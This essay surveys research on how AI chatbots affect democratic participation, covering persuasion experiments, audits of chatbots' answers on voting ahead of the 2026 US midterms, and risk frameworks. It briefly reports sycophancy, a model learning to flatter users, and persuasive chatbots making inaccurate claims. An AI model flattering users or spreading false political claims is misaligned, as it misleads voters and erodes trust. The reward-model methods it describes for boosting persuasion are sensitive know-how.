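# How AI affects democratic participation and political voice, and how risk frameworks treat these harms

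## How citizens influence government, and where AI could interfere

Democratic participation is what citizens do to influence public decisions, such as voting, writing to officials, signing petitions, commenting on proposed rules, organising and protesting. Political voice is their ability to make their views known to people in power and have those views count. Both depend largely on language, and since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, almost anyone has been able to get fluent political text from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text how to produce text. Researchers disagree about whether such systems weaken or widen citizens' part in government. Developers and lawmakers have had to decide whether harm to participation and political voice belongs among the risks they manage.

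Five possible harms come up repeatedly: chatbots that shift political opinions, wrong answers to questions about voting, fabricated campaign material, AI-written submissions that overwhelm public bodies, and people's loss of economic leverage when AI takes over their work.

### Having an opinion, acting on it, being heard

In 1972 the political scientists Sidney Verba and Norman Nie defined political participation as activities by which private citizens try, more or less directly, to influence who governs or what officeholders do. This is still a standard definition, and Van Haute and Paulis, in the textbook chapter *Political Participation*, draw four conditions from it: participation is an activity, it is voluntary, private citizens do it, and it aims at government, politics or the state. Later scholars added that it need not be legal, and the list of qualifying acts has grown to include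 boycotts and social media posts.

Scholars disagree about which activities count as political participation. Sairambay objects in *Reconceptualising political participation* that if watching the news or reading political blogs counted, the vast majority of people would be participants. On this stricter view, liking or sharing a political post is only "civic engagement" unless the person means to influence political institutions. The stricter view is more useful for judging AI, since someone who asks a chatbot about tax policy and comes away with a new opinion has not yet participated in politics.

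Many people have political opinions but never act on them. Van Haute and Paulis quote a 1995 explanation by Henry Brady and colleagues that people stay inactive because they can't take part, don't want to, or weren't asked. AI could plausibly affect all three, either increasing or reducing participation. An LLM can draft a letter for someone who lacks the skill or time to write it. A campaign can use an LLM to invite thousands of people to a meeting, or to persuade them that voting is pointless. Persuading people not to vote is a form of demobilisation, which covers both discouraging people from taking part and preventing them from doing so.

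Schlozman, Verba and Brady write in the introduction to *The Unheavenly Chorus* (2012) that political voice informs policymakers about what citizens want and gives them an incentive to respond. Political acts differ in how well they do each. An official learns from a vote which candidate the voter chose but not why, whereas a letter can include a lot of detail. The incentive to respond comes from whatever the official values or needs, such as votes, money, campaign work or cooperation with a regulation. Citizens can be heard without getting what they want, and because people want incompatible things, Schlozman, Verba and Brady ask for equal voice rather than equal results.

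Equal voice here means that politically active people resemble the rest of the population, even if most people aren't active, much as a few thousand well-chosen survey respondents can represent a country. In the United States, active people don't resemble the rest. In surveys from 1960, 1967, 1990 and 2008, the share of people doing anything political beyond voting rose steeply from the lowest fifth of the population by education and income to the highest. *Inequalities of Political Voice*, a memo for the American Political Science Association by Schlozman, Page and colleagues, found that researchers unanimously agree participation is extremely unequal. The effects of AI should therefore be compared with this unequal system, and a tool that made participation noisier might still make it more representative.

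### The loop between citizens and institutions

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes government as a loop with three stages, an idea from 1960s political science. This simple model helps show where AI could do damage. In the input stage, citizens send demands, preferences and information to institutions by voting, commenting, suing, protesting, petitioning or dealing with a government office. In the processing stage, institutions combine and rank these inputs and make decisions through legislative debate, court reasoning or casework. In the feedback stage, institutions announce and explain their decisions, and citizens use what they learn to contest them or to choose differently next time.

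What matters most in the model is the connection between the stages. Input has to make a difference to the decision, and citizens have to be able to understand the decision well enough to correct course. An agency could hold a comment period, issue a rule and publish its reasons, all on schedule, while the comments had no bearing on the rule. The five harms enter the loop at different points:

- Persuasion by chatbots works just ahead of the input stage, on the opinions that citizens later take to the polls or put in a letter.
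- Unreliable voting information does its damage at input, when a citizen who has already made up her mind misses the registration deadline or goes to the wrong polling place.
- Synthetic campaign content, such as cloned voices and fake accounts, mostly distorts feedback, because citizens judge politicians by what they see and hear of them.
- Mass-produced submissions clog the passage from input to processing, where a limited staff has to read whatever arrives.
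- Automation of work could loosen the tie between processing and feedback, because officials who need citizens' labour and taxes less have less reason to answer to them (one strand of the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, on which people lose influence as AI replaces their contributions).

These placements are rough. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the three-stage model a simplification, and they discuss fabricated content chiefly as a burden on processing, since journalists and public bodies have to check it. The model suggests where to look for harm but is not evidence of harm. They claim that all the failure modes in their draft are "already visible, to varying degrees", but concede that some of the cases supporting this claim needed no general-purpose AI.

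The same loop can be used to map AI's benefits. Giovanola (2026) argues in *AI and Democratic Citizenship* that risks and opportunities come from the same capabilities, and that the choices of developers, governments and civil society determine which people get. At the input stage, George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, point to projects that aim to raise voter registration and turnout. At the processing stage, they describe Engaged California, a state programme in which officials used an online consultation platform and AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, to make sense of residents' responses. Their description doesn't establish that residents gained influence through the programme. When George and Klaus's institute surveyed Californians in 2025, only 4 percent said that AI had significantly improved their access to government services, while 37 percent didn't know.

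### A thousand honest letters

These harms are hardest to see when nobody does anything wrong. Suppose a town plans to cut a bus route that two hundred residents need to get to work and another eight hundred would mildly prefer to keep. If a decent letter takes an evening to write, perhaps only the two hundred write, and the official who reads one can reasonably infer that the sender cares a lot. Now suppose residents can use an LLM to turn a one-line request into a decent letter in a minute, and all thousand write. The letters are all honest and come from real people, but only one in five, instead of nearly all, comes from someone who depends on the bus, and the official can't tell which ones from the writing.

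Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues illustrate the general point with a public-comment process that checks everyone's identity. Officials have long used coherence, style and volume as rough proxies for the effort and conviction behind a submission. Those proxies stop working once AI ghostwriting is everywhere, even if each submission is admissible. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, the version of the draft circulated in February 2026, instead used the example of one citizen who generates thousands of comments. The later example is more troubling because no single person is responsible for the problem.

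When AI makes letters easier to write, the official in the bus case also learns that a thousand people want to keep the route, where only two hundred had spoken up before. Willingness to spend an evening writing a letter was never a clean measure of conviction. It also depended on education, free time and confidence in writing, which is part of why well-off people have always spoken up more. The official learns less from an easy letter about how strongly people feel, but she may learn more about how many share the view. Whether that is a loss on balance depends on whether she has some other way to find out who needs the bus, such as asking them.

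### What a risk framework does

A risk framework is a document or law that sets out who must identify, assess and reduce AI harms, and which harms they must address. For example, a developer might identify the risk that its chatbot gives citizens a false voter registration deadline. It then assesses the harm, say by asking the model a thousand questions about deadlines and counting the errors. It needs a threshold, ideally set before testing, for the error rate at which it must act. Finally, it reduces the harm, perhaps by directing people who ask such questions to an official election website, and tests again.

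Companies and legislatures can both write such frameworks, but they differ in who controls these steps. A frontier safety framework is a developer's own framework for its most capable models. It commonly relies on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. The company chooses the harms, runs or commissions the tests, sets the thresholds and can later change them. A law binds every company within its scope, whether or not the company agrees. A regulator or court can enforce it, and only lawmakers can change it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues contrast the EU AI Act, a binding law that imposes heavier duties on riskier systems, with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. Organisations that follow the NIST framework map, measure, manage and govern their risks. A law can also require a company to write its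 own framework and follow it.

Probably none of this would catch the bus letters, because a tester who examined any one of them would find a polite, accurate text that a real person had asked for. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues contend that existing frameworks focus on harms to individuals and on particular uses, and offer few tools for effects that appear only in aggregate. They therefore want safety researchers to test institutions as well as models. Whether they are right about the frameworks depends on the wording of each one, which varies considerably.

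### How developers shape what a chatbot tells voters

Developers build an LLM in two broad steps, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict what comes next. It can then continue almost any text in almost any voice. The 2024 preprint *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, reports that models at this stage reflect a wide spectrum of political opinion. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they rated highly.

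A developer therefore does much during post-training to determine whether its chatbot takes sides on abortion, declines to answer or lays out the arguments. Post-training can also have unintended effects. Raters tend to favour replies that echo their own views, so a model can learn to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it had become too agreeable.

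A model's politics are hard to measure. Summerfield and colleagues describe studies that gave post-trained models multiple-choice political questionnaires and found that they leaned libertarian and progressive. Later work suggested that this result was partly due to the format, which left no room for the balanced replies the models mostly gave when people asked them ordinary questions. Those models are long out of date, but the same caution applies to questionnaires given to newer ones.

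### Attitudes, turnout and outcomes

Most of the experimental evidence about AI and politics consists of persuasion effects. A persuasion effect is the average difference in stated attitude between people who saw a message and a control group who did not. Researchers assign people to the groups at random so that the groups start out alike on average. For example, one group might talk to a chatbot that argues for a higher minimum wage, while the control group talks to it about something unrelated or does nothing. Everyone then rates their support from 0 to 100. If the first group averages 56 and the control group averages 52, the persuasion effect is 4 points. Summerfield and colleagues calculated this difference for early LLM experiments so that the results could be compared, and gave a margin of uncertainty for each.

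A 4-point effect might mean everybody moved by 4 points, or that one person in ten moved by 40 and the rest didn't move. It could also come entirely from people who already supported the policy and now support it a little more, so there is no fixed rule for converting points on such a scale into votes.

AI can change people's attitudes without changing turnout, the share of eligible (or, in some countries, registered) voters who vote. Van Haute and Paulis list these causes of turnout: education and income, interest in politics, a sense of civic duty, the habits of friends and family, parties' efforts to get people to the polls, and practical rules such as the day of the vote. A chatbot might make someone like a candidate more, but she still might not vote. To show an effect on turnout, researchers would have to compare voting rates, preferably from official records, between groups that did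 and did not encounter the AI.

Even an AI campaign that changes votes may not change who wins. Suppose candidate A would beat candidate B by 510,000 votes to 490,000, but a chatbot campaign for B reaches 100,000 of A's voters and persuades one in a hundred to switch to B. Those 1,000 switched votes cut A's lead by 2,000, to 18,000. If the campaign had instead kept the same 1,000 people at home, the lead would have shrunk by only 1,000. A wins either way, but if A had been ahead by only 500 votes, either campaign would have changed the winner. In real elections, campaigns also face opponents with chatbots, and nobody can rerun an election without the AI to see what would have happened.

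Both those who say AI has swayed elections and those who dismiss the risk make loose claims. George and Klaus write that a Russian operation using AI and other digital tools "reportedly influenced" the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, which a court then annulled. Giovanola's account of the same interference lists fake accounts, bots, TikTok's recommendation algorithm and paid influencers. The annulment was a legal judgment on how the election had been run, not a measurement of how many votes AI changed. George and Klaus also report the opposing view, that talk of generative AI's impact on elections has so far been "overblown", since 2024 passed without the widespread damage that many had feared. That is a fair judgment of the more dramatic predictions, but an effect of a thousand votes would be invisible in most national results. A citizen who stays home because a chatbot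 gave her the wrong date also loses her vote, even if it would not have changed the result.

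## Experiments on political persuasion by chatbots

Two large studies, published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025, found that chatbots can change people's political views. The changes lasted at least through the survey and, to some extent, a month later. In later experiments, newer models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, debating champions and professional canvassers. It is much less clear how many votes chatbots could change.

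### How researchers test a chatbot on voters

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *Science*) reports experiments on 76,977 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an LLM instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The experiments covered 707 positions and 19 models. Participants had to complete two exchanges to earn their fee and could continue for up to ten. They averaged seven, which took about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average persuasion effect across all versions of the chatbot was 9.4 points.

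The *Science* abstract of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, gives the number of participants as 76,977. The counts for the three studies in their preprint (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812) add up to that total. A summary of the paper on Fabio Giglietto's website lists a different figure, 42,357.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. They ran a fourth experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025) in the same issue of *Nature*, more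 than 2,300 participants in the US experiment exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model was instructed to be respectful, stick to facts and fit its arguments to the participant's stated political preferences.

The US conversations raised support for the favoured candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. In all three national elections, Lin and colleagues found larger effects than video advertisements typically have. In Massachusetts, where the conversations were about the legal status of psychedelics, the effect reached double digits. The effect may have been larger there because probably few Americans had a firm view on that issue, whereas most already had one of Trump in 2024. That would fit earlier research, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, showing that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about.

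Vargiu and Nai point out that the US chatbots were better at winning over a candidate's opponents than at strengthening existing supporters' commitment. This matters for elections because a more enthusiastic supporter still has only one vote. The chatbots were also more persuasive when discussing policy than when discussing the candidate's personality.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In the *Science* experiments, larger models were more persuasive, and each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pre-training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Post-training could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although outside estimates put the two at the same size. By comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues predict that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.19 points. They found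 no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among the commercial models, which companies had post-trained in different and undisclosed ways.

The researchers also tested two ways of post-training models to persuade. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations increased the shift in participants' opinions by 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. The second method used a reward model, a separate AI system that predicted how far each possible reply would shift the participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. Without the reward model, open models (ones anyone can download and modify) shifted opinions by 7.3 points and commercial models by 9.8. Using it added 2.32 points for open models but only 0.63 for commercial ones.

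The reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots and get around the safeguards on commercial ones. This is plausible, but the gain depended on the reward model, which they made by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations for which they knew how much each participant's opinion had moved. An imitator would need substitutes for both the fine-tuned GPT-4o and the conversation data.

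Personalisation added 0.43 points. Some models received the participant's initial rating and reasons, and others also received details such as age, gender and party. Many people have feared this kind of tailoring more than any other technique since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy claimed to target voters using their personal data. The small effect is reassuring up to a point, but the comparison measures only the value of knowing more in advance, because a chatbot with no personal data can still respond to the objections someone types.

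The choice of prompt made a larger difference. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.34 points. Telling it to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.60, a gain of 27 percent. Prompts that told the model to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing, were less persuasive than the simple instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues think information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, explains these differences. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion, and information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in effects between the versions they tested.

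In March 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) cast doubt on that explanation. It tested the same information prompt on seven newer models, with 19,145 participants in two experiments, and found no overall advantage. The topics were a $15 federal minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. The main results give the change in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, rather than points on a 100-point scale. OpenAI's GPT-5 moved that share by 20.4 percentage points with a plain prompt, but by only 11.0 with the information prompt. For GPT-4.1, the effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

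With the information prompt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 17.4 to 20.3 and xAI's Grok 4 rose from 10.4 to 13.7. Both gains are small relative to their margins of error, and models from the same two companies gained less than one percentage point in the earlier experiment. The evidence that the prompt lowers GPT's performance is stronger, because the result appeared in both experiments with two different GPT models.

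To find out why, Chen and colleagues used other LLMs to score 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not change opinions more than the others did. Conversations in which the chatbot urged some action, such as phoning a state representative, changed opinions much more. But a chatbot may urge action only once the person has started to agree, so the urging could be a result of persuasion rather than its cause. The two teams also measured different things. Chen and colleagues rated the prominence of evidence on a scale of 1 to 5, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims, and a chatbot can make many claims without naming a source.

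### More claims, more errors

In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 factual claims from the chatbots' messages and had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of each from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.84. Of the claims, 81 percent scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

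Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given the information prompt, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent with other prompts. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive. The reward model made open models more persuasive but 2.22 percentage points less accurate.

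Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, personalisation and post-training shifted opinion by 15.9 points on average and by 26.1 points among people who started out opposed. These chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or roughly seven, were inaccurate. The average chatbot made 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent, or about one, were inaccurate.

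The study found no evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the versions, extra inaccurate claims added no persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is also avoidable. Training models on successful conversations made them 4.89 percentage points more accurate and barely changed how persuasive they were.

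In the US, Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues found that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their rivals, even though they had instructed the models to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that this may be because persuasive chatbots exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. Voters who hear from a right-wing candidate's chatbot could end up worse informed than voters who hear from a rival's, even if neither campaign intends it.

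### Advertisements, champions and canvassers

The harm that a chatbot adds depends on how its persuasive effect compares with that of the methods campaigns already use. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice. The 2 to 3 points in Lin and colleagues' US experiment are hard to compare directly with that figure because they measure support rather than votes, and the two studies involved different people.

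Chen and colleagues made a more direct comparison by showing some participants a 30-to-60-second campaign video advertisement. On in-state tuition, the advertisement raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the advertisement's effect was 5.9 points and the chatbots' was 13.6. The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers adapted the advertisement's figure from their earlier study. That study had used Claude 3.5 and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. In the new experiments, Claude models had the largest average effects and Grok had the smallest, though Grok's effect was still larger than the advertisement's.

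The chatbot had more time to persuade people than the advertisement did. A typical conversation in the first experiment contained 614 words from the chatbot, far more than fit into a one-minute video. The 13.5-point effect of a single advertisement is also a reason for caution about the method, because it is many times what advertisements achieve in real campaigns. Part of the reason is that support for a policy is easier to shift than a vote, but these viewers were probably also easier to persuade because they were paying attention and answered the question immediately afterwards, conditions that also help a chatbot.

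It is fairer to compare chatbots with humans who also persuade through conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people and AI models argue for the same ten UK policies with participants who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The researchers later gave 43 of them eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed how the AI would have replied at any point in their past conversations.

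| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders.

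The AI's lead came mostly from how fast it could write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to type a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the limited AI or the normal one, so this is some of the best evidence that volume matters. The result also limits the claim that AI is a better persuader than people, because a canvasser on a doorstep doesn't have to type, and nobody in these experiments argued face to face.

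The last of the 2026 experiments measured donations. Participants talked about the charity Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

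So chatbots can change behaviour, at least when acting takes little effort and the opportunity is immediate. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite their earlier work, in which AI persuaded people to sign petitions. In that work, the effects on attitudes and on actions could be unrelated, and conversations full of facts were less effective at getting people to act politically. Researchers therefore can't estimate a chatbot's effect on turnout from its effect on opinion.

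### From a survey answer to a vote

The effects of persuasion fade over time. In the *Science* experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the US election experiment. In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people who had discussed UK policies five to ten months earlier and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect, as had the effects of both the AI and the canvassers on donations.

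A rough estimate of the votes at stake multiplies five numbers:

*lasting vote changes = voters × share reached × share who finish the conversation × effect × share of the effect that lasts*

Lin and colleagues' US result allows a rough estimate of how many votes a chatbot could change in an electorate of one million. The middle of their range is an effect of 2.5 points, about a third of which lasts a month. The other inputs are assumptions. If a campaign reaches 10 percent of voters and 10 percent of those finish a conversation, 10,000 people complete one. If each point of effect means that one person in a hundred switches sides, the chatbot changes 250 votes, of which about 83 remain changed a month later.

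The table repeats the calculation for a campaign that reaches half of all voters and gets half of them to finish. It also covers a ballot measure on an unfamiliar topic, with the same assumed rate of fading and an effect of 10 points, which is the bottom of the double-digit range in Massachusetts.

| Contest | Conversations finished (assumed) | Effect (points) | Votes changed at once | Still changed after a month |
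|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates, modest campaign | 10,000 | 2.5 | 250 | 83 |
| Candidates, enormous campaign | 250,000 | 2.5 | 6,250 | 2,083 |
| Ballot measure, modest campaign | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 333 |
| Ballot measure, enormous campaign | 250,000 | 10 | 25,000 | 8,333 |

Each vote that switches sides changes the margin by two, so the 83 votes in the first row would narrow a lead by 166, which would matter only in a near tie. The 8,333 in the last row would shift the margin by almost 16,700 votes, enough to reverse a result closer than about 1.7 percentage points, but only if a quarter of the electorate discussed politics with a campaign's chatbot.

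The two assumed shares can make a far bigger difference than the choice of model. Changing them from the modest campaign's values to the enormous campaign's multiplies the result by 25, while the most persuasive of Chen and colleagues' late-2025 models had less than twice the effect of the least persuasive. The result also depends on timing, because the effect has little time to fade after a conversation on the eve of the election but may almost disappear after one held many months earlier. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that for future research.

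The cost per changed vote depends heavily on the same shares. Suppose a campaign had to pay voters for their time at the rate used in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, about £12 an hour. A 14-minute conversation, the median length in their policy experiments, would cost £2.80. With the candidate effect, it takes 120 conversations to change one vote that stays changed a month later, at a cost of about £336. With the ballot-measure effect, the cost would be about £84. Neither figure includes running the model or finding the voters. If people talked to the chatbot without payment, the cost would fall to whatever the campaign spent to attract them, which an experiment on paid volunteers can't measure.

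### What changes outside a paid survey

The participants had agreed to take part and were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this is a smaller problem than it seems, because their results barely changed when they weighted the sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education, and because participants chose to continue well beyond the two exchanges required for payment. Still, a person taking a paid survey is in a very different situation from someone who receives a campaign text while cooking dinner. The researchers also say it is unclear how far people will sustain demanding political discussions with AI outside a survey, and they consider this perhaps the most important limit on real-world effects.

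Lin and colleagues' participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's (2025) summary. Knowing this may have put them on their guard, so a covert chatbot might be more persuasive. But a campaign's chatbot might be less persuasive in real life, because voters who recognise it can close the window.

If two opposing sides ran the campaign in the first row of the table equally well, each would change 83 votes and the lead would stay the same. Lin and colleagues' US chatbots could persuade people in either direction, so some cancelling is likely. The effects would not cancel out if one side had more money, a better model or a model that refused less often. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could tip a contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for. So far the models have rarely refused such tasks.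 In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbots carried out the persuasion task in every conversation, and in the second the researchers noted a single refusal, by Claude. Developers decide in their safety frameworks whether to treat persuasion as a risk that calls for stronger limits.

The main results of these papers measure opinions, candidate preferences and small donations, not turnout. Lin and colleagues analysed voting likelihood and vote choice in their supplement, but a stated likelihood of voting doesn't show whether someone voted. The experiments therefore show that chatbots can shift political opinion, but not whether they can raise or lower turnout.

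Argyle (2025) called AI "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive" in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on both December papers. The 2026 results make that judgment look too cautious for text conversations, where AI is now more persuasive than trained professionals, but it still seems about right for elections as a whole.

### When persuasion by evidence serves voters

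Persuasion is an ordinary part of democracy, and voters aren't harmed when they change their minds because they learned something relevant and true. Chatbots that use facts to argue could improve on existing political advocacy, much of which is selective or misleading. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. A cheap, capable chatbot could also help a small charity or a residents' group that can't afford canvassers.

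Whether information-heavy persuasion is good for voters depends on why it works. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that their data can't distinguish. Each claim might strengthen the case slightly, a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Under the first two explanations, voters respond to the content, so they benefit if it is true. Under the third, a chatbot could persuade people with many weak arguments, and a human opponent who types 54 words at a time would seem wrong just because they type more slowly.

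Participants were also poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. If voters can't filter out the errors, accuracy depends on the companies that train the models and on campaigns, which write the prompts and care most about winning.

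A chatbot can give a voter a one-sided picture even if everything it says is true. Suppose it gives an undecided voter twenty true facts about jobs that might be lost if the minimum wage rose, and none about the workers whose pay would rise. She would know more than before but could be further from the view she would reach after hearing both sides. If she hears the other side from a rival campaign or a friend, little harm is done. The danger is greatest when the chatbot is her only source on a question she knew little about, which is also where the Massachusetts experiment suggests that chatbots have their largest effects. Telling her that she is talking to an AI may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

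## Chatbots as voting advisers in the 2026 US midterms

The chatbots in those experiments had instructions to persuade. A voter who opens ChatGPT before an election is more likely to want information, such as when registration closes or who is running for county commission. Ahead of the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, several organisations put questions like these to the leading chatbots and graded the answers. The share with a factual error ranged from zero to almost 40 percent, depending on the organisation and its questions. Two of the organisations also counted answers on voting procedure that could mislead a voter, and one put the share at about 6 percent and the other at 12 percent.

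### Who asks, and what they want to know

The following figures describe general chatbot use, though they are easy to mistake for figures on voting. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), a report from an organisation that supports state election officials, cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of US adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. The report also puts the share of adults who use chatbots to search for information at about four in ten. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* appears to give the same figure, but as 42 percent of chatbot users, which would be only about a fifth of adults.

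In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, a nonpartisan group, two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to search for election information, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, had written earlier that only a small proportion of voters knowingly used chatbots this way. The word "knowingly" may explain much of the gap, since 60 percent of adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and people probably differ on whether those count as AI tools. In the National Conference on Citizenship survey, only 40 percent trusted AI tools on when, where and how to vote, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*.

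For *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates*, NPR interviewed voters who used chatbots to compare candidates for governor, check viral claims and research minor races that get little news coverage. One of them, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, spent hours going through his whole ballot with ChatGPT. OpenAI lists more practical questions in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), including how to register, where to vote and which deadlines apply.

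Some people want a chatbot to choose candidates for them. NPR's reporters posed as three New York voters (a liberal, an independent and a conservative) and asked five chatbots for recommendations. All five declined at first. When the reporters pressed, for instance by claiming to be in a hurry, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI gave them lists of names, and only Gemini still declined. These refusals were weak, but the reporters had supplied the criterion themselves, for example by asking for the most left-leaning candidates on abortion. That is close to a factual question, and a correct list serves a voter who cares mainly about abortion well.

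### What the auditors tested

The consulting firm Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG). ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested the free default models of six developers on ten states' rules. States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested the major chatbots on election conspiracy theories, and Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, asked about both candidates and voting.

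| Audit | Sample | Subject | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFPG, in NPR | 7 chatbots and search tools, October 2026 | Voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| IFPG, in NPR | The same | Voting logistics | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | 6 models, 900 English answers, June 2026 | Voting rules | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
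| de la Fuente and colleagues | 6 models, 900 Spanish answers, June 2026 | Voting rules | Outdated or inaccurate | 18% |
| States United | 497 answers, autumn 2025 | Registration and election dates | Any verifiable error | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United | 402 answers, early 2026 | Voting rules, candidates, counting | Any verifiable error | 0% |
| Forum AI, in AFP | 8 models, 2026 | Candidates and voting | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |

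The ISD researchers wrote a full correct answer to each question from official sources, then had seven analysts grade the chatbots' answers against it. Their 12 percent figure excludes another 16 percent of English answers that were correct but incomplete. Under their coding rules, an answer belonged in that group if it left out a required step and a voter who followed it could therefore miss a deadline, be turned away or lose her ballot. So 12 percent is probably too low an estimate of the share of answers that could lead someone to lose a vote. Adding the two groups gives 28 percent, which is probably too high because some omissions were minor.

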